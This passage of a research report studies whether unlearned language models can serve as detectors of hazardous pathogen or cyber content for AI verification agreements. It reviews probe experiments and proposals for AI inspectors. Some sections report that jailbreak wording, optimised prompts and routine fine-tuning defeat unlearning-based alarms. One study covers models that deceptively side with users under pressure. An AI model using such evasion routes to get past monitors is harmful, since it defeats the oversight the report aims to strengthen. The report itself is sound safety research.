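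Chen and colleagues come closest to directly testing an unlearned model as a hazard detector, in an extension they call forget-data detection. They classified individual prompts as relevant or irrelevant to the forget set, using the unlearned model's entropy and three other statistics of its predictions. On an even mix of relevant and irrelevant prompts, accuracy was above 70% for every unlearned model. If errors were split evenly between the two groups, a detector with 70% accuracy would wrongly flag 30% of harmless texts.

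RMU might do better with a detector designed for it, because the reference values came from an NPO version of Zephyr-7B, and NPO lowers entropy on hazardous questions whereas RMU raises it. But the result may be too high if the team used the same prompts as in the main experiment, where it gave the WMDP questions alone but gave the MMLU questions with their answer options and a request for analysis. The detector could then have been responding to the difference in format. One of the statistics also requires the original model for comparison.

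### False alarms on harmless subjects

Li and colleagues reported accuracy on four MMLU subjects related to the unlearned material. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy in virology from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and in computer security from 65% to 45%. Accuracy in college biology and college computer science changed much less. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

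A rough calculation turns these scores into false-alarm rates. Suppose that the junk reduces the model to guessing on a share $d$ of the questions and leaves its accuracy on the rest unchanged. Then

$$d = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - 25}.$$

The table gives $d$ in per cent, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
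|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 84 | 89 | 82 |
| MMLU virology | 97 | 108 | 63 |
| MMLU college biology | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 83 | 84 | 79 |
| MMLU computer security | 50 | 64 | 40 |
| MMLU college computer science | 4 | 16 | −8 |

Values above 100 or below 0 come from noise, since each MMLU subject has only 100 to 166 questions, but the pattern is still clear. On Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, harmless virology questions seem to trigger the disruption at least as often as hazardous ones. Mixtral separates the two a little better, and all three models partly separate hazardous computer security questions from ordinary ones. General biology and computer science questions cause few false alarms.

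The absolute values are less reliable than the comparison between subjects. Jang and colleagues found that the RMU version of Zephyr-7B failed to begin its reply with an answer letter on 63% of the WMDP biology questions, which suggests less disruption than the 84% in the table. A detector that relied on visible breakdown might miss about a third of the hazardous questions. The projection could still be high on some of those questions, because a moderate amount of junk may not spoil the reply.

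The accuracies also can't show whether harmless virology produces as much junk as hazardous virology, because once there is enough junk to block the answer, more of it doesn't lower the score. If hazardous texts produced twice as much junk as harmless ones, a well-chosen threshold on the amount of junk could separate the two, even though the model fails on both.

### Topic, style and hazard

For biology, RMU learned from research papers on one side and Wikipedia articles on the other. Those differ in topic, but also in style, and only some of the difference has to do with danger. The three explanations make different predictions about when the alarm should go off:

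| Text | Alarm tracks topic | Alarm tracks style | Alarm tracks hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on making a virus more transmissible | yes | yes | yes |
| Paper on a vaccine against the same virus | yes | yes | no |
| Paper on plant genetics | no | yes | no |
| WMDP biology question | yes | no | yes |
| Textbook question about viruses | yes | no | no |

The evidence so far best fits the explanation that unlearned models react to a text's topic. RMU models break down on short exam questions, which don't look like research papers, and Yi-34B's activations stayed normal on general biology papers, so style alone can't explain the reaction. Hazard alone can't explain the collapse in MMLU virology scores. The models may still react to the whole topic but more strongly to its dangerous parts.

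Matched pairs of papers could test whether the projection tracks hazard or only topic. Biosecurity experts would choose, say, 200 pairs of papers from outside the forget set. The papers in each pair would study the same virus and have similar methods, length and date, but only one would describe how to make the virus more dangerous. Researchers would run all 400 papers through an RMU model and count the pairs in which the hazardous paper has the higher projection. A result near 50% would mean that the projection doesn't distinguish hazardous papers from others on the same topic, and one near 100% would mean that it tracks hazard or something that closely accompanies it. With 200 pairs, the standard error at 50% is 3.5 percentage points, so even a result of 60% would be unlikely to be due to chance.

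The test would need two controls. A simple classifier based on word counts should do badly on the pairs, because otherwise differences in vocabulary could explain the result. Researchers should also project the original model's activations onto the same direction, to check that RMU created the difference. The test would not show whether a separately trained hazard probe could tell such pairs apart, because the probe could use features that RMU ignores.

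A similar test for cybersecurity might take less work. To build the cybersecurity forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for keywords such as "firewall bypass", had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those rated 9 or higher. They told the model to give high ratings only to text detailed enough to carry out an attack, so a passage that just discussed attacks would score lower. The rejected passages would share many keywords with the accepted ones, so they would make good harmless counterparts, but the hazard labels would come from a model instead of experts.

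Training RMU with retain texts that more closely resemble the forget set might also make it a more precise detector of hazardous text, but the first results are discouraging. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with two kinds of retain set, one drawn from Wikipedia and the other from the same field as the forget set. In biology, the same-field retain set shared 20.8% of its single words and 5.5% of its two-word sequences with the forget set.

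With Wikipedia as the retain set, RMU lowered the biology score from 64.7% to 28.8% and left MMLU at 56.9%. With same-field texts as the retain set, the biology score fell only to 48.5%, and MMLU dropped to 51.9%. Disrupting hazardous biology with RMU while preserving harmless biology was apparently difficult, even after an extensive search over settings. The study's own method, SRMU, concentrates the disruption on features that are more active on the forget set than on the retain set. It lowered the biology score to 38.3%, with MMLU at 52.5%.

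SRMU's improvement suggests that the trained layer contains some features that separate hazardous from harmless biology. But the study doesn't report accuracy on harmless biology by itself, so SRMU may just be disrupting both kinds more. Neither result measures how well hazardous text can be detected.

### Alarms from other unlearning methods

NPO leaves a signal in the model's predictions, although it gives a detector no junk direction to use. On hazardous questions, the NPO versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had entropies close to zero, so they were almost certain of each next token even though the text was meaningless. Forget-data detection was consistently most accurate for NPO models.

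NPO models often produce gibberish on harmless questions too. When asked what structural interventions in public health typically target, the NPO version of Yi-34B produced a string of unused special tokens, while the RMU version answered normally. On MMLU questions, that NPO model's replies had almost no words in common with the original model's. A detector that looks for gibberish would therefore often flag harmless questions. Entropy might still separate hazardous from harmless questions, but the threshold would have to be set separately for each model, because on MMLU questions NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's entropy and raised Yi-34B's.

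Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, put an alarm of this kind to practical use. They applied gradient ascent to four small Llama and OLMo models on 40,000 examples of harmful content, while also training them to answer medical questions. On forgotten inputs, such a model predicts every token in its vocabulary with nearly equal probability. The distance of its predictions $p$ from a uniform distribution over $V$ tokens is

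$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform}) = \log V - H(p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. When the predictions were close enough to uniform, the system treated the input as forgotten and returned a fixed refusal in place of the gibberish.

On plainly worded harmful questions, the attack success rate was 0% for all four models. This was a fairly easy test, since models with only the medical training gave harmful answers to no more than about 19% of these questions. When the researchers wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts, between 21% and 42% of the attacks succeeded. Because the system blocks everything it flags, each success is a hazard that the alarm missed. On OLMo-2-7B, 42.1% of one set of attacks succeeded, compared with 45.9% for the model without unlearning, so the alarm hardly helped against those attacks.

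Sasaki and colleagues found that the jailbreak wording moved the model's activations for harmful questions closer to those for ordinary instructions. RMU may be less sensitive to wording, since rewriting the WMDP questions as poems or conversations barely changed an RMU model's score. But Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the RMU model's lost accuracy with optimised prompts, and those prompts probably also keep the alarm from going off.

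The proposed alternative, exclusive unlearning, makes the model forget everything outside a chosen field, here medicine. At most 0.3% of the jailbreak attacks then succeeded. Such a model flags unfamiliar text, so it also flags much that is harmless. Many of the general instructions and questions that it didn't flag concerned health or biology. This would be a serious gap in a biosecurity auditor, because a question about a dangerous virus could look much like a medical one. The experiments used general harmful requests and didn't test for this gap.

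Refusal training gives a signal that is easier to read, since the refusal itself is the flag. In the same experiments, models trained to refuse with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, let through between 2.5% and 29% of the jailbreak attacks. This was better than the gradient-ascent alarm on all four models. But a refusal is normally a response to a request, and an auditor would mostly be reading documents that contain no request. It isn't clear that a model trained to refuse questions about viruses would react to a paper about them.

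Routine updates could also disable an alarm that depends on unlearning. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned an exclusively unlearned model on 400 ordinary instructions, attack success rose to about 40%. In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, training on ten harmless texts restored most of the lost biology answers, which suggests that the junk had largely gone or no longer disrupted the later layers. An auditor's owners would need to retest its alarm after any further training.

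## Trained hazard classifiers and comparison with models that never learned the material

An auditor's owners could train a linear probe on the auditor's activations, using labelled hazardous and harmless texts, and use it to flag hazards instead of relying on the junk that unlearning produces. No known study has tried this on a model unlearned with WMDP material, so the case for it rests on related experiments. These suggest that such a probe could recognise hazardous topics, but give less reason to expect it to make fine distinctions within a topic. It is also unclear whether the probe would need any hazardous knowledge left after unlearning, because one trained on a model that never saw the hazardous texts might work equally well.

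Training an answer probe can teach it facts that researchers then mistake for residue. This is less of a problem for a hazard probe, which is supposed to learn from its training texts. As long as the probe works on new documents, the owners have little reason to care where its ability comes from. The origin matters only for deciding whether detection depends on residue.

### Probes on models after unlearning

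One of the closest tests on language models is in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026), which studied deception in QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Both often answered a question correctly when asked plainly, but agreed with a user's wrong answer when their instructions told them to please the user. The researchers trained each model to answer with those instructions as it had without them. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 66.6% to 0.7% on QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% on the DeepSeek model.

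They then trained linear probes to tell from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the model was under pressure. The probes were 99% accurate before unlearning and between 93% and 99% accurate afterwards. The models' behaviour changed much more. On QwQ, the share of written reasoning that mentioned the user dropped from 99.8% to 34%, and both models started to ignore harmless instructions. A model can evidently act as if it hadn't read part of a prompt even though a probe can still detect that part from its activations.

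This only partly applies to hazardous knowledge. The pressured prompts differed in wording from the neutral ones, usually by an extra instruction and a wrong answer, so a classifier given only the words would probably have done as well. By design, the training also left the models' factual knowledge alone, whereas RMU disrupts everything the later layers do with a hazardous text.

The probes did badly when Tang and Khanna trained them on a harder task, predicting on which questions the original model would give in to pressure. Their AUC was at most 0.68 on QwQ and 0.58 on the DeepSeek model, where 0.5 is guessing. Similarly, an auditor's activations might show that a paper is about influenza but not whether its method would make the virus more dangerous.

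A probe trained before unlearning could also misclassify prompts if reused afterward. At layer 8, the direction that separates pressured from neutral prompts barely changed. At layer 56, the average position of pressured prompts along the original direction moved from +176 to −171 on QwQ and from +210 to −126 on the DeepSeek model. An old probe might therefore classify pressured prompts as neutral at that layer, even though a newly trained one still separates them from neutral prompts.

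In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether probes can recognise text that a model has memorised, such as the opening of a software licence. For each memorised text, they wrote a paraphrase in the same style. They trained the probe on several pairs and tested it on a pair it hadn't seen, so that it couldn't succeed by learning particular words. As a baseline, they ran the same test on two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Across layers, the probe beat this baseline by an average of 35 percentage points on the small model Pythia-70M, 19 on GPT-2 Medium and 30 on Mistral-7B.

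Five unlearning methods, including RMU, left a probe's accuracy at 100% in a small transformer trained to recite one inserted sentence. Four of the methods showed the same pattern on Pythia-70M. The single-sentence result is weak evidence because the probe may detect the words themselves, but the Pythia result suggests that unlearning can stop a model from reciting a text while leaving the text recognisable.

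Recognition could also be weakened with little effect on recitation. Removing the probe's direction at one layer of Pythia-70M cut the probe's advantage over the baseline at that layer from 64 points to 16, yet the model recited the texts almost as well as before. If hazard recognition and knowledge of hazardous facts are similarly separate, an auditor could in principle keep one without the other. This is only an analogy, because whether a model has memorised a text is a different property from whether the text is hazardous.

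Rupa and Andy also warn against treating low probe accuracy as evidence of erasure. Training a model to remove the information their probe detects pushed raw accuracy below 50%. A probe that is almost always wrong is as informative as one that is almost always right, so they report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This correction also raises the scores of uninformative probes. Their main measure on Pythia-70M takes the best result from several layers, and with randomly shuffled labels it gave a corrected accuracy above 92.9% in one case out of twenty.

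### Moving a hazard probe to an altered model

The owners might prefer to train the probe on the original model and keep using it after unlearning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested this kind of reuse for two other changes. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: one fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and the developer's own chat model.

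The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt it wasn't trained on and on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic requests and benign requests that sound harmful. The last two columns of the table are for OR-Bench and the base models.

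| Base model | AUC on XSTest | Change on distilled model | Change on chat model | AUC on OR-Bench | Benign but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 0.840 | 29% |

The probes lost almost nothing when they moved to a successor, and on OR-Bench the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. To see how much that should matter, let $d'$ be the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in units of their spread. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

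$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to $d' = 1.81$. In the simplest case, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ leaves the old probe with a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. For 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower the AUC only to about 0.87. The actual loss was smaller still. On the distilled models the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could get, compared with a predicted 82% to 86%. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes don't read.

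The probes were much less reliable as filters. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. When Tsatsos instead set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

That failure arose between two collections of prompts rather than between two models. But on the distilled models, the default threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts, so changing the model can also raise the false-alarm rate even when the AUC hardly changes. An auditor's owners would have to recalibrate the threshold after unlearning, using documents like those the auditor will inspect.

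It is also unclear how much better the probes are than simply counting words. A classifier that saw only the text of the prompts had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below every probe. On OR-Bench its AUC was 0.640, and the probes' advantage was smaller, between 0.03 and 0.20. If a word-based classifier could sort hazardous papers from harmless ones equally well, an auditor would have no use for the model, and two governments could share the classifier instead and avoid the trouble of unlearning.

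Tsatsos didn't test unlearned models, but RMU leaves a model's early layers unchanged. On Zephyr-7B it changes nothing before layer 5, so for any given document the residual stream entering layer 5 is the same as in the original model, and a probe that reads it there will give the same score. On Yi-34B this holds up to the input of layer 13. Any hazard recognition a probe can get from these early layers therefore survives RMU. Nobody seems to have measured how much that is, and the layers that worked best for Tsatsos were later, between 12 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32.

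After the edited layers, the old probe also has to deal with the junk. If RMU adds a vector $s\hat{u}$ to the original activation $h$, where $\hat{u}$ is the junk direction, the probe's score becomes

$$w\cdot(h + s\hat{u}) + b = (w\cdot h + b) + s\,(w\cdot\hat{u}).$$

The amount of junk $s$ is large on hazardous texts, so it raises their scores and helps the detector if $w\cdot\hat{u}$ is positive, but lowers them if $w\cdot\hat{u}$ is negative, in which case the detector may rate hazardous texts as the safest. The junk could distort the scores even of a probe nearly perpendicular to it. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If the probe and the junk have that cosine, junk ten times as long as an ordinary activation would still shift the score by about ten times as much as an ordinary activation contributes along a random direction.

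The owners could avoid the shift by replacing $w$ with $w - (w\cdot\hat{u})\hat{u}$, which gives the same scores as ablating the direction $\hat{u}$ and then applying the old probe. Because the junk's direction varies between layers, they would need to test the correction at the layer the probe uses.

A probe trained afresh on the RMU model wouldn't have this problem, but it would probably learn to detect the junk, which is a strong signal. It would then raise the same false alarms on harmless virology as the built-in alarm, unless it was trained on enough harmless virology to avoid them. Success with such a probe would be weak evidence that the hazardous facts remain.

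### Image classifiers that never saw a class

Testing a model that never learned the material shows how much recognition is possible without residual knowledge. Researchers have run this control on image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. They leave one class of images, such as airplanes, out of the training data. Then they train a linear probe on the model's activations for images of every class, including the omitted one, and measure how often the probe identifies the omitted class.

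In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) did this with ResNet-18, a standard image model, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They left out each class in turn and averaged the results. The table gives percentage accuracy on the missing or forgotten class. The last column uses a simpler readout, which assigns each image to the class whose average activation is nearest.

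| Model | Normal output | Linear probe | Nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| Unlearned with SVD | 0.0 | 61.8 | 34.5 |

Random labelling trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on those images with ordinary training on the rest. SVD suppresses directions in the activations that distinguish the forgotten images. For a class the retrained model had never seen, the probe was right 77.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transferable features. A model that can tell birds from trucks has learned features of wings, sky and metal, which also help identify airplanes.

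Random labelling left the forgotten class nearly as recognisable as in the original model and more recognisable than in the retrained one, so some information from the forgotten images probably remained. NegGrad+ and SVD made the class harder to recognise than in the retrained model, which never saw it. An unlearned auditor could therefore be a worse detector than one that never trained on the hazardous texts, because unlearning can damage features the model would have learned from harmless data anyway.

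Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, report a much lower figure for the same architecture and dataset. Their probe was 98.2% accurate on the forgotten class in the original model but only 45.1% in the retrained one. They conclude that the class is no longer linearly separable after retraining.

To compare the two results, it helps to allow for guessing and ask what share of recognition doesn't depend on having seen the class:

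$$\text{share} = \frac{R_{\text{never}} - R_{\text{chance}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{chance}}} .$$

$R_{\text{never}}$ is the probe's accuracy on the retrained model, $R_{\text{original}}$ is its accuracy on the original model, and $R_{\text{chance}}$ is 10%. Gao and colleagues and Yong and colleagues both find that much of the recognition remains without exposure to the material, but the share is 80% in the first study and 40% in the second.

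The experiments differed in several ways. Gao and colleagues trained from random weights, averaged over all ten classes, and measured accuracy on separate test images. Yong and colleagues started from weights already trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Their plots for this setting show airplanes as the forgotten class, and they seem to have measured accuracy on images used in training. The pretraining can't easily explain the lower figure, since extra classes should give a model more transferable features. Airplanes may be harder than the average class, but neither study isolates that effect.

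The difference more likely comes from how the researchers read the activations. On Gao and colleagues' retrained models, the linear probe was 77.4% accurate and the nearest average was 47.1% accurate, so the choice of readout alone can produce a gap as large as the one between the studies. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for only ten passes through the data, at a low learning rate of 0.001.

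A short run favours whatever stands out most in the activations. Consider a simplified probe that minimises squared error by gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$. Along a direction in which the activations have variance $\lambda$, the share of the solution it has learned after $t$ steps is about

$$1 - e^{-\eta\lambda t} .$$

If each step used 128 images, ten passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 3,900 steps, and $\eta t$ would be 3.9. The probe's weights would then be 98% of the way to their final values along a direction with variance 1, but only 32% of the way along one with variance 0.1. A retrained model's activations vary mainly along directions that separate the classes it was trained on. The differences that distinguish an unseen class probably lie along lower-variance directions, which a short run would miss.

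The accuracies on the other classes fit this explanation. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the retrained model's accuracy on those classes fell from 94.7% by itself to 90.5% with the probe, evidently because the probe had learned to assign some of their images to the new class. In the study by Yong and colleagues, it fell only from 98.7% to 98.3%. Training the second probe for longer on the same models would test the explanation directly. If its accuracy on the forgotten class rose towards 77%, the two studies would largely agree.

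The amount of related material left in training also seems to matter. The table shows the linear probe's percentage accuracy on the removed classes in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

| Dataset | Classes removed | Original model | Retrained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 94.0 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 75.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 75.9 | 60.9 |
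| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 60.8 | 46.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66.1 | 30.4 |

Removing one CIFAR-100 class did not reduce accuracy, and the increase may mean that the probe applied the new label too often. Each ten-class removal took out two whole families of related classes, and accuracy fell by 15 points. Similarly, a language model trained on all of virology except papers on enhancing viruses might recognise those papers easily, while one trained without any virology would have less related knowledge to draw on.

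### Language models that saw less of the material

An image probe classifies pictures into ten visibly different kinds of object, which is unlike deciding whether a paper is dangerous. Evidence from language models would be more relevant, but no known study compares hazard probes on an original model, an unlearned model and a data-filtered model.

Rupa and Andy made the closest comparison, using a Pythia-70M model with random weights and no training. Their probe for memorised text beat its baseline by an average of 32 points on the pretrained model and 19 points on the random one, so more than half of the apparent signal was available in a model that had memorised nothing. The signal in the random model was strongest in the first layer and gone by the last, while in the trained model it peaked in the middle. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so the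 early-layer signal probably reflects wording. Researchers should run the same check on a probe of an unlearned auditor before attributing its success to leftover knowledge.

In other cases, a model clearly needs exposure to material to recognize it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar. In one version, each symbol could expand into any of six randomly chosen pairs of lower-level symbols. They then fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only three of the six. The model soon almost stopped producing the other three, which had made up half of its output. But for orders of magnitude more training steps, it could still interpret them when they appeared in a sequence and predict what came next nearly as well as possible. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one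 behaved similarly.

Halving the learning rate doubled the time until the model stopped producing the deleted expansions but roughly quadrupled the time until it stopped understanding them. This suggests that an auditor might still recognise material long after it has lost the ability to produce it. However, the experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss term that targeted the deleted rules the way RMU targets hazardous text.

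Because the expansions were random, a model trained only on the three kept ones could not have worked out what the deleted ones stood for, so the unlearned model's understanding of them had to come from earlier training. Dangerous virology is much less arbitrary. A paper on making a virus more transmissible shares its vocabulary, laboratory methods and much of its reasoning with harmless papers, so a data-filtered model should recognise a lot of it. But the steps that make the work dangerous may have no close counterpart in the permitted texts, and on those steps the model would be more like one trained on half the grammar.

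Studies of toxic language suggest that exposure to it helps models recognise it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on text filtered for toxicity to different degrees. Heavier filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at identifying it. Models trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, were the best at identifying toxic text. This is evidence against assuming that a data-filtered model will recognise hazards as well as an unfiltered one.

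In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. With more toxic text in training, toxicity became easier to separate from other features with a linear direction in the activations, and a linear hazard probe relies on this kind of separation. Toxicity also became easier to suppress by steering the activations while the model ran.

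Neither result settles how much exposure to hazardous material helps a model detect it. Toxicity is largely a matter of tone, slurs and insinuation, so filtering out most toxic text also removes most examples of that language, and the model may not learn what certain expressions mean. Filtering out papers on enhancing viruses, by contrast, would leave the technical vocabulary in thousands of harmless papers. On the other hand, the difference between a harmless and a dangerous paper may be subtler than the difference between polite and abusive text, in which case exposure might matter more.

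These studies also varied the models' training data and did not apply unlearning. They can show that exposure to toxic text helps a model recognise it, but not that this benefit would remain after RMU.

### A test with data-filtered models

A direct test would use three language models of the same design: one trained on all the data, a copy of that model after unlearning, and one trained on data with the hazardous material filtered out. The filter should leave ordinary virology in the data, because otherwise the filtered model could do poorly simply because it knows no virology.

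Researchers would train the same kind of probe on each model, using matched pairs of hazardous and harmless papers like those proposed for testing RMU's alarm, with the same word-count control. No virus should appear in both the training and test pairs, so that a probe can't succeed by learning the names of dangerous viruses. For an RMU model, they should repeat the test with the junk direction removed.

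Comparing two models requires more test pairs than testing one. With 200 pairs, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points if their errors are independent. Detecting a 5-point difference at two standard errors would take roughly 800 pairs. Testing every model on the same pairs should reduce that number, because the models will tend to make errors on the same pairs.

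The table gives the main possible results, assuming that the probe works well on the original model and that the word-count classifier does not.

| Probe on unlearned model | Probe on data-filtered model | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Works well | Works equally well | Residue is unnecessary for detection. Harmless training data teaches enough. |
| Works well | Works badly | Detection benefits from exposure to the hazardous texts, and unlearning left that benefit in place. |
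| Works badly | Works well | Unlearning damaged features that harmless data would have provided. |
| Works badly | Works badly | Detection needs exposure, and unlearning removed or hid what it provided. |

If the probe worked equally well on both models, the owners would have little reason to keep residue in the auditor. They could use the data-filtered model, or look for unlearning methods that erase more, without expecting detection to suffer. If the probe worked well only on the unlearned model, making the auditor safer might make it worse at detecting hazards. It might still be possible to improve safety without harming detection, because the residue that helps a probe recognise a hazard may differ from the residue that holds the answers. To find out, researchers would have to remove one kind of residue and measure the effect on the other.

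Intermediate results are more likely than these extremes. A data-filtered model might match the original at telling virology from chemistry but fall well behind at telling a vaccine study from an attempt to enhance the same virus. Testing the models on both tasks would show where training on the hazardous material starts to matter.

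## Arguments about which inspection tasks the remaining signal could serve

How well an unlearned auditor must recognise hazards depends on its task. Suppose the two governments give it 100,000 transcripts from one developer to find out whether any involve work on enhancing pathogens. Each transcript records what a user asked a model and what the model did. The auditor could flag transcripts about dangerous viruses, rank them for human experts, judge whether a laboratory plan would work, or look for disguised pathogen work.

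Recognising hazardous topics is probably enough for flagging and somewhat useful for ranking. Judging a plan requires the knowledge that unlearning aims to remove, and finding disguised work may require it too. These are inferences from experiments that didn't test unlearned models as auditors.

### Proposals for AI inspectors

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left detecting unauthorised uses of AI to future work. Other proposals would use an AI inspector for part of that task, but they differ in what the inspector must know and what it may report.

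Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest to the two governments' situation. In this design, devices on a data centre's network capture evidence of what its AI systems do, and a sealed environment checks random samples of that evidence. Rival states might agree on a list of approved models and a list of banned uses, such as helping unapproved users with high-risk biological work.

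Checking whether a model is on the approved list is mechanical, but deciding whether its output is evidence of a blacklisted use takes judgement. Cankaya warns that keyword matching can fail at the second task, especially against someone trying to evade it. The draft describes two inspectors built on language models. One takes a data centre's power use, temperature and similar measurements, and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that led to the verdict. The other takes private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

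Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using a model as a trusted third party. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, be capable of the task, and run under limits on input and output that the parties can verify. In their example, a regulator and a company agree on a model and a prompt, and the model, which can output only YES or NO, reports whether the company stores private data insecurely.

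Gemini-1.5-Flash was not capable enough to check solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle reliably. When tested, its accuracy was 35%, and it accepted only 14% of the correct solutions. That model is long out of date, and the puzzle has little to do with reading transcripts. But an auditor still needs to be capable enough to check what it inspects, which is a problem for an unlearned model because its owners have deliberately made it incapable of some tasks.

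Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an auditor that would need to know more. Two organisations jointly hire it and specify its questions. It reviews one organisation's data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions, along with how satisfied it is with its access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Noticing that a pathogen project's records are incomplete would presumably take some knowledge of how such projects work. Forethought considers this kind of auditor technically difficult because it may need to be very reliable.

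An article on the national security site Lawfare points out that all parties can inspect code down to the byte, which they can't do with a human inspector. This advantage applies more to the software around an AI auditor than to the model itself, since nobody can interpret the changes that the unlearning method RMU makes to a model's weights.

### Four inspection tasks

| Task | Question about a transcript | Is hazard recognition enough? | Main evidence |
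|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging a topic | Is it about dangerous viruses? | Probably | RMU models react strongly to hazardous questions and little to general ones |
| Ranking for experts | Which should an expert read first? | Partly | The reaction separates topics, but may not separate dangerous virology from harmless virology |
| Judging a plan | Would it work? | No | RMU models score near chance on hazardous questions |
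| Finding disguised or new hazards | Is this pathogen work that doesn't look like it? | Probably not | Jailbreak wording got many harmful requests past an unlearning-based alarm |

Flagging is the inspection task with the most direct support, though an alarm based on RMU would also go off for harmless virology. It is less certain that the results apply to transcripts, because most of the experiments used short questions, while a transcript mixes conversation with the model's reasoning and its commands to other software. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes tools that present such transcripts to an automated auditor in blocks, one per message, with the reasoning and commands written out. In a pathogen project, many of those blocks could be ordinary-looking commands that don't contain the name of a virus.

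A topic score would rank virology above tax advice, but experts would mostly need help choosing among virology transcripts. None of the experiments described so far shows that an RMU model can rank work on enhancing a virus above a vaccine study of the same virus. Tang and Khanna's deception probes did much worse on the harder of their two tasks, which is a reason to doubt that success at the easier ranking would carry over to the harder one.

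Judging whether a plan would work takes nearly the same ability as answering hazardous questions. Suppose someone turns a four-option question about a laboratory method into four plans that differ only in the option they use. An auditor that could reliably tell which plan would work would have answered the question, even if it could output only YES or NO. Its owners could limit how many plans anyone submits, but removing the knowledge would also remove the auditor's ability to judge the plans.

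Whether the auditor needs to judge if a plan would work depends on the agreement. If the rule forbids any attempt to enhance a pathogen, a plan that would fail is still a violation, so the auditor doesn't need to make that judgement. If it forbids only help that would make a real difference to an attacker, someone has to assess the plan.

People could disguise pathogen work by rewording it, using code names, or spreading it over many transcripts. Simple rewording seems to have little effect on an RMU model, but jailbreak wording got many harmful requests past the gradient-ascent alarm that Sasaki and colleagues tested.

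Hazardous work may be harder to detect when it is spread across several transcripts. Barez and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can emerge from combinations of seemingly harmless knowledge. If each transcript contains one harmless piece, a detector that scores them separately has nothing hazardous to detect. Recognizing the hazard would require understanding the whole project. A new method may also be hard to detect, because it may not resemble anything in the forget set or in a probe's training texts.

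### False alarms when hazards are rare

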